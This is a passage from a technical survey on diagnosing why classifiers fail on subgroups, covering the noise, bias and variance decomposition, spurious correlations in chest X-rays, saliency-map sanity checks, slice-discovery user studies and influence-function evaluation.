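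The list of missing features also depends on the threshold δ. When the researchers set it high, they found too few relevant features, and performance fell. A feature counts as covered if it is active in even one seed example, which may be far too few, so the method can overlook a subgroup that is present but underrepresented.

The missing features also don't seem to be specific to one model's weaknesses. When Li, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct to detect toxic requests, texts based on Llama's missing features improved its score by 1.6 to 5.1 points more than texts based on Qwen's own. Llama's features may simply describe the task better. Finding out whether robbery in particular was underrepresented would require retraining with only the robbery texts.

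## The case that too little data is often the wrong diagnosis

Even if the pet classifier fails on cats in snow and those errors form a tight cluster, a sceptic can still doubt that it needs more photos of cats in snow. Wrong labels, a spurious correlation or glare could produce the same pattern. The trained model doesn't show how training would have turned out with other data, so it is easy to blame missing data and hard to refute that explanation by studying the model more closely.

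### Rare examples and wrong labels look alike

D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, tested whether a common signal can separate two of these causes, rare images and mislabelled ones, which call for opposite remedies. The signal was the probability that the network gave to each image's label. In one version of their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments, a fifth of the training images were unusual for their class and another fifth had shuffled labels. Both kinds got low probabilities, and the overlap grew during training until ranking the images by probability no longer separated them.

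The unusual images separated from the mislabelled ones only when the researchers changed the training. After three passes through the data, they began adding flipped and cropped versions of the 20% of images with the lowest probabilities. The unusual images then rose in the ranking, while the mislabelled ones mostly stayed near the bottom.

Shuffled labels are probably an easy case, because they follow no rule that a network could learn. Jones and Glocker studied a systematic error, where a quarter of the diseased patients in one group were labelled "healthy". They found no significant loss of accuracy in datasets where the images reveal little about group membership. In chest X-rays, which clearly reveal a patient's sex, the model did worse on the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected. An auditor who saw only these results could easily blame a shortage of X-rays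 from the mislabelled group.

Studying the dataset as well as the model doesn't always show why the model fails. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) points out that label bias can't be detected from the data alone, because it is a mismatch between what somebody recorded and what the developer wanted to predict.

### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give the sceptics' argument a mathematical form. Imagine training many models on different random samples of the same size. For a given input, the main prediction is the answer that most of these models give. The best possible answer is the one that is most often correct for inputs that look exactly like this one. The error then has three parts:

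- noise, which is how often even the best possible answer is wrong;
- bias, which is 1 if the main prediction differs from the best possible answer and 0 if it doesn't;
- variance, which is how often a single model differs from the main prediction.

Averaging over a group gives

group error = noise + bias + variance

For squared errors, the total is the unweighted sum of the parts. When each answer is either right or wrong, the noise and variance terms are multiplied by weights, which can be negative.

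Suppose that 80% of photos with a certain white blur in snow show cats. The best prediction is "cat", and the noise is 0.2. If 70% of the models predict "cat", the bias is 0, the variance is 0.3 and the error rate is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. More data might make all the models predict "cat", which would lower the error rate to 0.2 but no further. If only 30% of the models predict "cat", the main prediction is wrong and the error rate is 0.62. If more data then made all of them predict "dog", the error rate would rise to 0.8.

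More data of the same kind mainly reduces variance. Reducing bias may require a more flexible model, and reducing noise requires new information, such as a second photo from another angle. Chen and colleagues also prove that when two groups differ in noise, no model can have equal error rates for both unless it is given more information or does worse than the best possible model. Unequal accuracy in such cases is not a sign of a fault in the training set. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) gives a medical reason to expect such differences: breast cancer can look different in men and women because their tissue differs in density.

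Testing a single trained model measures only its total error, which combines variance, noise and bias. A developer can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data and counting how often the models disagree. Noise and bias are much harder to estimate because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes, the best possible classifier is usually unknown.

### Learning curves

Chen and colleagues therefore measure how the error changes with the amount of data. They retrain on random subsets of different sizes and fit a curve like the one from Rolf and colleagues, but with a single falling term:

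error = α·n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training examples from the group. The floor, δ, combines the noise with any bias that more data can't remove.

Suppose the pet classifier's error rate on cats in snow follows 1.5/√n + 0.15, and its error rate on photos with glare follows 0.2/√n + 0.28.

| Training examples from the group | Error on cats in snow | Error on photos with glare |
|---|---|---|
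| 25 | 45% | 32% |
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 400 | 22.5% | 29% |
| Unlimited | 15% | 28% |

With 100 examples of each, the error rates are identical, but collecting 300 more photos would help a great deal with snow and hardly at all with glare. The developer can find this out without collecting any more photos by retraining with only 25 examples of each, which would raise the error rate to 45% in snow and to 32% with glare.

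The floor is harder to estimate than the slope. The curve 1.15/n^0.29 has no floor, yet it nearly matches the error rates in snow at 25 and 100 examples, and it gives 20% at 400. Chen and colleagues warn that the falling term tends to dominate at practical dataset sizes, which makes the floor, δ, difficult to estimate.

Their results on real data don't all favour the sceptics. They first predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000. The model missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. Raising the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people shrank the gap between these rates by 40%, and they estimated from fitted curves that unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 points. But the model also wrongly classified 11% of the lower-earning men and 3% of the lower-earning women as high earners, and they estimated that this gap would stay at about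 8 points however much data they added.

The second task was to predict from doctors' and nurses' notes which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only about 3% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Retraining with different amounts of data suggested that data from more patients would not help, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed histories.

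For the third task, predicting a reader's rating from the text of a book review, too little data was a good explanation. The squared error was 0.358 for books by women, which had 18% of the reviews, and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted error floors were almost equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, and changing the share of reviews of women's books supported the diagnosis. But floors this low are hard to believe, because they imply that a review's text almost completely determines its rating.

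### A shared threshold

Groups can also have different error rates because of a threshold chosen after training. An X-ray classifier usually gives each image a score and reports disease if the score is above the threshold. If one group's scores are all slightly higher, that group gets more false alarms and fewer missed cases, even if the classifier separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both groups.

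*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 117 chest X-ray classifiers at two US hospitals. It measured separation by AUROC, the chance that a random X-ray with the disease scores higher than a random one without it. Within each hospital, no classifier's AUROC differed significantly between race groups, but false alarm rates did for 107 classifiers in one hospital and 54 in the other. The median gaps between the highest and lowest groups were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease.

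Balancing the data at an early stage didn't help. The median gap in false alarms within hospitals was 9.6 points when the underlying network had first trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each race group, and 9.3 points for a network with random parameters. This is only partial evidence against scarcity, because the final classifiers still learned from unbalanced data. The tests could also have missed moderate differences in AUROC, and the researchers didn't try separate thresholds.

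Pooling the two hospitals' data also gave a misleading result. In the combined data, 40 of the 117 classifiers had significant race differences in AUROC, probably because the race groups came from the hospitals in different proportions.

### Chest drains and the gap between men and women

*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) investigates a performance gap between men and women in classifiers that look for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Earlier research had found such gaps even after training on equal numbers of each. One proposed cause was the shadow that breasts cast on the X-ray, but *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) reports that cropping the breasts out of the images did not reduce the gaps.

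Olesen and colleagues trained networks on two public X-ray collections, with one image per patient and equal numbers of men and women. Their slice discovery method clusters the network's activations separately for patients with and without the disease. It then ranks the clusters by the average squared difference between the network's confidence and the true label (1 or 0).

The best and worst slices contained different shares of patients with chest drains. Existing drain labels showed that the network was consistently more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, for both sexes and whether or not the lung had collapsed. It did badly on patients who had either a collapsed lung or a drain but not both.

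This could explain the gap between the sexes because men and women did not have drains equally often. In one collection, among patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women had a drain. The difference in AUROC between men and women in this collection was highly significant when the test set kept the natural shares of drains, but not when the shares were made equal.

The likely cause is therefore a spurious correlation, and more X-rays of women would be a poor remedy. About half of the collapsed-lung patients whose images were labeled for the presence of a drain had none, so that subgroup wasn't small either. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the best and worst slices also differed in other illnesses, and a gap that is no longer significant may still exist.

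The method also suggested a new explanation for a similar gap in detecting atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses air. The researchers checked 100 images from each of four slices for heart-monitor wires. Among patients without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95% of the images in the worst slice and 10% in the best. Among patients with it, they appeared in 50% of the images in the worst slice and 99% in the best. The network seems to use wires as a sign of the disease, but the count doesn't show how much of the gap this causes.

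### When balancing fails

If a correlation is the problem, a developer might try to remove it by rebalancing. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out when this is enough. They studied joint balancing, which gives each training example with label Y and attribute Z the weight

P(Y)·P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

Suppose 10,000 pet photos are half cats and half dogs, and 200 show snow, 180 with dogs and 20 with cats. A cat in snow gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.002 = 5, and a dog in snow gets about 0.56. The 20 cat photos then count as 100 in total, as do the 180 dog photos, so snow no longer predicts the label.

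Schrouff and colleagues prove that an ideal model trained on the balanced data will ignore the attribute if two conditions hold in the original data:

- among photos with the same label, the features of the animal that do not depend on snow also have no statistical link to it;
- among photos with the same background, all other features carry no information about the label or about those features of the animal.

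A second misleading feature breaks the condition about other features. For example, if sofas also tend to appear with cats, balancing for snow still leaves sofas as a clue. Features that depend on both the animal and its surroundings, such as fur that is white only in snowy places, also break the condition.

In one demonstration of this, a network had to sort handwritten digits into small and large. When a strip of coloured noise was the only misleading feature, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%. When a green cross was added whose position also correlated with the label, worst-group accuracy after balancing was only 56%. Worst-group accuracy after balancing was zero when the colour depended on both the digit and the attribute.

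The condition about the animal's features usually fails when the input causes the label, as when a review's text leads readers to rate it as helpful. Balancing can then create a new link between the useful content and the misleading attribute. A later attempt to make the model ignore the attribute may also discard useful content.

These conditions guarantee success, but balancing can still help when they don't hold. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, compared with an overall accuracy of 84%. To find out what was still wrong, the researchers started from a network pretrained on a large photo collection. This raised accuracy but did not clearly even out the errors. They then trained on the original data with a penalty for predictions that depended on gender among people with the same hair colour. If mixed features were the problem, worst-group accuracy should not have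 dropped, but it fell to 15%. This suggested that a second attribute was also misleading the model, so adding more photos of blond men would probably not fully solve the problem.

### Hypotheses and the evidence that separates them

Defenders of diagnostic tools can reply that the tools are only meant for generating hypotheses. Olesen and colleagues describe slice discovery this way, and it led them to a better explanation than breast shadows. The tools also find failures that ordinary checks miss. On one collection of chest X-rays, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were at around 90%. Dividing patients by their recorded details revealed no group with accuracy that low. Bissoto and colleagues likewise found larger gaps between discovered groups than between demographic ones.

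This defends the tools well, but it doesn't justify a developer acting on their output without testing it. A wrong hypothesis takes little work to test, but collecting new data because of it can be expensive and even harmful. When Ceccon and colleagues mislabelled a fifth of a disadvantaged group's positive examples, including the group in training often gave slightly less equal results than leaving it out.

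The competing explanations make different predictions, and a developer can check many of them with the data already at hand.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too few examples | Models trained on different samples disagree about the group, and its error rises steeply when they train on fewer of its examples |
| Wrong labels | Independent experts reject many of the labels, and correcting them reduces the error |
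| Spurious correlation | Errors depend on whether the feature is present, and the gap closes when its share is equal across groups in the test set |
| Shared threshold | The model separates the classes equally well in each group, and separate thresholds close the gap |
| Model too simple | A more flexible model does better with the same data |
| Missing information | Experts who see only the same inputs also fail, and a new measurement reduces the error |

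The evidence may still fit more than one cause, and Raynal and colleagues argue that "not determined" is then a legitimate result. Adding photos of cats in snow to the training set can't show whether the classifier fails because it saw too few snow photos or because it learned to associate snow with dogs, since the new photos would address both problems. Removing most of the photos of dogs in snow is more informative because it weakens the association while leaving even fewer snow photos. If the classifier then makes fewer errors on cats in snow, a shortage of snow photos can't be the whole explanation.

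## Do heatmaps and error clusters lead people to true conclusions?

Developers often get their ideas about why a model fails from a heatmap or a slice of the data. Researchers have two ways to check whether these ideas are true. They can plant a fault in a model and see whether people find it, or they can ask people to describe a suspected weakness, then measure the model's accuracy on new examples that fit the description.

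### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the model

A heatmap can help explain a model's errors only if a different model would produce a different heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests of whether heatmaps meet this condition. First, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and computed a new heatmap at each stage. Second, they trained networks to over 95% accuracy on shuffled labels, which is possible only by memorising them, and compared the heatmaps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

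Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map however many layers were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines without using any model. Such a map can easily convince a developer, because a bird classifier should use the bird's outline.

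Integrated Gradients still showed a recognisable bird shape after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of its scores were unrelated to the original signs. Because the formula multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, a heatmap of the absolute scores can resemble the photo even when the gradients are noise.

These results depend partly on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the random-parameter test on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version because its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. In a photo with one central object, a map of outlines and a map of the evidence may look alike, so the original test can't always distinguish them. A method can pass either version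 and still mislead people, because the test only checks whether its maps change with the model.

### Which planted faults people find

Heatmaps revealed one kind of planted fault. In their 2020 experiment with birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo, Adebayo and colleagues compared each photo's heatmap with the same method's heatmap of the background alone. Their measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, so the maps reflected the misleading background. No method scored above 0.70 against a stricter reference that gave the whole background full weight and the animal none.

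The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. When the researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, the heatmaps of those images were similar to the maps from a network trained on the same images with correct labels (similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99). Someone looking at such a map would be unlikely to notice that the label was wrong.

The same study asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photos of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The heatmaps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photo) or Integrated Gradients. The median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 respectively for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background,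 for which individual ratings varied widely. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some recommended the model anyway.

People rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because its predictions were wrong. They hardly used the heatmaps. The same was true for a model whose top layer had random parameters and for one tested on unfamiliar breeds. This may be because many people can recognise dog breeds. A developer who can't read X-rays wouldn't have that advantage, and the study doesn't show whether heatmaps would help more then.

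A simulated version of this test gave a similar result. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a network to stand in for the user, reasoning that people can't find a fault if the information they're given doesn't reveal it. The network detected label errors with over 95% accuracy when it received dog photos with the classifier's predictions, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy when heatmaps replaced the predictions.

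Explanations did help with a different data fault. The researchers took census records and replaced the ages of some people who earned over $50,000 with the average age, 38, as a careless developer might do to fill in missing values. They then trained a model to predict income and used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the input features. Participants saw plots of these scores for 1,000 people at a time and judged whether the model had the fault. They were right 67% of the time, compared with 41% for participants who saw only the model's predictions. Each group had just 20 people, but the simulated user showed the same pattern. It was right every time with SHAP scores for 1,000 people and 63% of the time with scores for one person. The fault is a pattern across many records, so no single explanation shows it clearly, and the same is probably true of many data gaps.

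### Misleading features that nobody suspects

In the bird experiment, the researchers knew that the background was misleading. A developer looking for the cause of a failure usually doesn't know which feature to look for, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. They called a model faulty if adding the feature to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

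The heatmaps usually marked the tag or the stripes when the image contained them, but no method reliably revealed the blur. The maps also gave false positives. In dog photos with a tag, the plain gradient maps of faulty models had a similarity of 0.71 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, compared with 0.76 for normal models, which ignored the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

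The researchers then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a model, on the same 1-to-5 scale. They warned half of them about possible misleading features. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, and others saw the most influential training images. A third group saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images. The control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

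| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered people's rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so people became less sure of the model but did not reject it. They rejected it only when they had a warning and used TCAV, which can test for a hospital tag only if someone has thought to look for one. Influential training images did not help people tell sound models from faulty ones, which they rated the same.

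Sometimes the misleading feature is absent from the failing image, so a heatmap such as Grad-CAM can't show it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch the researchers had added to the training images. It then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. The researchers traced the error to the patch by finding the most influential training image and computing which of its pixels had mattered. Similarly, when a classifier misses a collapsed lung because the patient has no chest drain, a heatmap can't show the missing drain.

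Recent evidence suggests that false alarms are common. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photos. In the first version, 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the photos of each animal had it, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with the label.

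The researchers then computed heatmaps for test photos with and without the watermark and measured how much of the score fell on the watermark area. The presence of a watermark in the photo explained over 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Heatmaps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarked photos. One of the five heatmap methods was layer-wise relevance propagation, with the settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to find the tag on the horse photos.

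This weakens the horse case as evidence for heatmaps, but the discovery still stands because of the paste test. The tag's conspicuousness can't fully explain why it was highlighted, since the neural network's maps did not highlight the same tag.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case that heatmaps can track what a model has learned. It criticises a common test, which deletes the parts of an input that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. For a model that detects security flaws in code, deleting the top 20% of words lowered the score by 72%, less than the 88% drop from deleting a random 20%. The paper proposes keeping the input fixed and gradually training the model to respond to a small added trigger. A good heatmap should cover more of the trigger as the model comes to depend on it. In one example, the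 coverage of plain gradient maps correlated at 0.98 with the model's response to the trigger, compared with 0.61 for a rival method. The paper also reports that methods chosen with such tests were better at detecting spurious correlations.

The photo stays the same throughout this test, so the trend can't be explained by how conspicuous the trigger is. Clark and colleagues may have found a much weaker effect of training because their watermark was only a partial clue, while a trigger can decide the answer by itself. The two results suggest that developers should compare several models' heatmaps for the same photo, for example before and after removing a suspected feature from the training data.

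An uninformative heatmap can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people studied a classifier's decisions and then predicted its answers for new images. People who saw maps that marked the eye-catching parts of each image, without reference to the classifier, predicted its answers less well than people who saw no maps.

Researchers still often measure whether people like heatmaps instead of whether heatmaps lead them to the right conclusions. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate whether maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the model's classification. A map that showed only outlines could score well on both questions.

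### What people conclude from slices

People can describe slices in words, and anyone can check the description, which gives slices an advantage over heatmaps here. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran the most informative test of this kind in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photos, without planting any faults. For each of five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and four random sets of misclassified photos, making 60 slices in all.

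The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they looked at 20 photos with the errors marked in red, described a group on which the model does badly, and selected the photos that matched their description. Each slice was shown to three participants, and the study produced 180 descriptions in total.

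To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to find photos in the test set that resembled it, and kept up to 40 that really matched. They counted the description as correct if the network missed the object at least 20 percentage points more often in these photos than in typical photos of the same object. They found enough matching photos to test 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 70 of those were correct.

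The rate was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, while PlaneSpot's was not. This is good evidence that slice discovery can help, and the faults were natural rather than planted. But about a quarter of Domino's testable descriptions were wrong, as were about half of PlaneSpot's. A correct description also shows only where the network does badly, and the study did not examine why.

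The researchers could not test 44 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photos for each. This is most likely to happen with rare groups, so the percentages are least informative about the groups most likely to be underrepresented in the training data.

Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors. Their descriptions of these slices fitted about 13 of the 20 photos on average, compared with 9 for random errors. But the number of photos a description fitted was a poor guide to whether it was correct, with a rank correlation of only 0.06 among the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices.

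The three readers also disagreed about what they saw. They all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the 40 slices from the two algorithms, and for 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. A developer working alone would not find out that a colleague might have blamed the failure on something else.

### How a slice of errors can mislead

A coherent slice of errors can mislead people who look only at the errors. Suppose the pet classifier gets 90% of 10,000 held-out photos right, including 90% of the 1,000 that show snow. It then makes 1,000 errors, 100 of them on snow photos. Snow appears in a tenth of the errors and a tenth of the photos, so the classifier does no worse in snow than elsewhere.

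Snow photos have similar embeddings, so an algorithm may group 20 of those 100 errors into one slice. The developer sees 20 snowy photos, all misclassified, and concludes that the classifier fails in snow. But the classifier gets 10% of snowy photos wrong, and the slice can't show that rate because it leaves out the snowy photos the classifier got right.

Domino's heavy weighting of predictions makes this more likely, because it separates the 100 snow photos the classifier gets wrong from the 900 it gets right. Johnson and colleagues suggest that coherence failed to predict correctness in their study because of such one-sided samples. Measures such as manifold compactness don't solve the problem, since the 20 snow photos could be very close together.

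The slice might still point to a real weakness that "snow" describes too broadly. Perhaps all 20 photos were taken at dusk, and the classifier fails on snow at dusk. To check this, the developer also needs to see snow photos that the classifier gets right.

### Testing a description on new photos

The most direct remedy is to collect new photos that fit the description, without regard to whether the classifier gets them right. A classifier that is right on 90% of snow photos should make about 10 errors on 100 new ones, while one that is right on 70% should make about 30. A sample of 100 is therefore usually enough to tell the two rates apart.

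Johnson and colleagues found that CLIP tends to return clear, typical views, which makes it hard to collect a fair sample. Their network recognized the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photos that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photos. So in their main analysis, they compared one CLIP sample with another. They also tried two alternatives. The first compared the matching photos with all photos of the object. The second did the same, but searched for photos that fitted the description better than they fitted the object's name alone. The table shows how the percentage of correct descriptions changed.

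| How the researchers checked the descriptions | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching photos against typical photos | 35 | 49 | 73 |
| Matching photos against all photos | 20 | 41 | 53 |
| Second kind of search, against all photos | 48 | 67 | 89 |

The methods rank in the same order each time, but the percentages vary so much that none of them is a reliable estimate of how often people are right. The developer can avoid this problem by drawing held-out photos at random and marking which ones show snow before looking at the classifier's answers. But if snow appears in 2% of photos, finding 100 snowy ones means going through about 5,000 photos, and rarer groups take longer.

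Looking for counterexamples may take less effort. Many tools help users find more examples like the ones that suggested the idea, which can strengthen a false belief. Johnson and colleagues propose that tools instead retrieve examples that contradict the idea, such as snow photos that the classifier gets right. A handful of these isn't enough to measure accuracy in snow, but it can prompt a developer to revise the description before spending money on new data. Several participants in the study similarly asked to see more photos than the 20 in the slice.

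*SpurLens* (2025) automates part of the checking for models that take both images and text. For each suspected cue, such as an object that often appears beside a bench, an object detector ranks photos by how likely they are to contain the cue. The method then compares the model's accuracy on photos at the top and bottom of the ranking. This avoids the selection effect because the ranking doesn't depend on which photos the model gets wrong. In 20 randomly chosen cases, the accuracy gaps had a correlation of 0.99 with gaps based on human labels. The check is therefore practical when an object detector can recognise the cue, but it would be harder for something like dusk.

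People can also help while the algorithm is still searching. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), the algorithm selects examples, and a person labels whether each one belongs to a suspected group of errors. In tests on toxic comments, labeling the examples whose membership was most uncertain gave accuracy comparable to using the full set of labels. These labels make the boundary of a group clearer, but a well-defined group can still give a false impression of the model's accuracy on similar inputs.

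Other recent evaluations mostly test the algorithms rather than the people who use them. *CB-SLICE* (2026) still scores methods by how well they recover known failing groups. *GH-ESD* (2025) introduces a benchmark with annotated slices for locating individual objects, because earlier benchmarks mainly covered classifying whole images. These scores are useful for comparing algorithms, but they can be computed only when someone has already established where the model fails. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard evaluation, partly because different people define the attributes of the same images very differently. Its own check retrieved 20 held-out images that matched a slice, which is too few to measure accuracy precisely.

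The older results probably apply only partly to tools in which a language model writes the description. In 2023, Johnson and colleagues cited evidence that such descriptions were often nonsensical. Current models write much better ones, and a single model with fixed instructions should be more consistent than three different students. But a model given only 20 snowy errors has the same biased sample as a person would, so it may well produce the same wrong description, only more fluently written. A language model may be more useful for checking the description, by labelling a large random sample as SemSlicer does.

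## Do influence scores predict what retraining does?

Influence scores estimate how a model would change if it were retrained on different data, so researchers can check them by changing the data, retraining, and comparing the retrained model with the estimate. Since 2020, these checks have shown anything from near-perfect agreement to none, partly because researchers disagree about what a good score should match.

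### Agreement with retraining and retrieval of known examples

Many researchers judge influence scores by how well they match the results of retraining. In a leave-one-out test, they remove one training example, retrain the model and record how the loss on a test example changes. They repeat this for other training examples and compute the correlation between the scores and the recorded changes.

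The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the removal of many examples at once. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it in four steps:

1. Draw several random subsets of the training set, each leaving out the same share of the examples, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its loss on the test example.
3. Predict each of these losses from the scores. With influence functions, the prediction is the original loss plus the scores of all the examples left out.
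4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and true losses.

An LDS of 1 means the scores rank the subsets correctly, and 0 means they do no better than chance. The LDS ignores the size of the effects. Suppose models trained on four different subsets have losses of 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.4 on a photo of a cat in snow, while the scores predict 1.21, 1.22, 1.23 and 1.24. The LDS is 1, but a developer who used these scores to decide how many snow photos to collect would badly misjudge the number needed.

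Other tests measure retrieval. Researchers take training examples that they know contain what the model needed for an answer, and check whether a method ranks them near the top. Precision is the share of the top-ranked examples that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant examples that appear near the top.

A method can do well on retraining tests and badly on retrieval tests, or the reverse. If 50 training documents state the same fact, each one, like a near-copy, has a leave-one-out effect close to zero. A retrieval test, however, scores a method on whether it ranks all 50 at the top. A model may also depend on documents that don't state the fact.

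In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on about 1.6 million examples from a dataset whose annotations record which examples state which facts. They then removed all 11,522 examples that stated any of 50 facts the model had learned, and retrained. Accuracy on those facts fell by only 9 percentage points. It fell by 30 points when they instead removed the same number of examples ranked highest by EK-FAC, an influence function method that approximates the curvature efficiently. On average, EK-FAC's selection contained only 17% of the examples that stated a given fact, so it would have failed a test of whether it retrieves those examples.

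### Fragile scores or a different question

Koh and Liang found that influence functions matched retraining well for a network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether they also did so for other networks. They began with a network trained on measurements of iris flowers, which was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The scores had a rank correlation with retraining of 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too.

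For the handwritten-digit test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 in the network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. For CIFAR-10 photos, the correlation in ResNet-50 was 0.36 for the photo with the highest loss but only 0.09 for one with a median loss. This difference is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to explain failures, since failures have high loss. But Basu and colleagues computed these correlations only over the 40 training images with the highest scores, and in the small network, the scores of less influential images matched retraining much less well.

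On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both photos tested, but the retraining results were themselves unreliable. When the researchers trained the original network for two more passes through all the data, the loss on one of the photos fell by 0.68. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. They suggested measuring the influence of groups of examples instead.

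Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered a different explanation of the mismatch. They divided it into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can reach a different solution from retraining that starts at the current parameters, and the formula describes only small changes from the current parameters.
- Damping, the constant that makes the curvature invertible, acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
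- Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so further training changes the model even if nobody removes any data.
- The formula treats the effect of removing an example as proportional to the example's weight, when the true relation is curved.
- The software only approximates the product of the inverse curvature and the gradient.

In all the neural networks they tested, the starting point, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of the mismatch. The formula was a good approximation to something else, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). This is the set of parameters θ that minimises

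(1/n) · Σ_i D_i(θ) − (1/n) · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · |θ − θ̂|²

where θ̂ is the current set of parameters, z is the example to remove and λ is the damping. D_i(θ) measures how far the model's output on training example i has moved from its current output. The model has to get worse on z while keeping its other outputs and its parameters close to what they are now. For the model with a single number, and without damping, this gives exactly the same result as retraining.

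For neural networks, the results can be very different. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 randomly chosen training images, one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the true changes, measured in three ways. The table gives the rank correlations for handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the current parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
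| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
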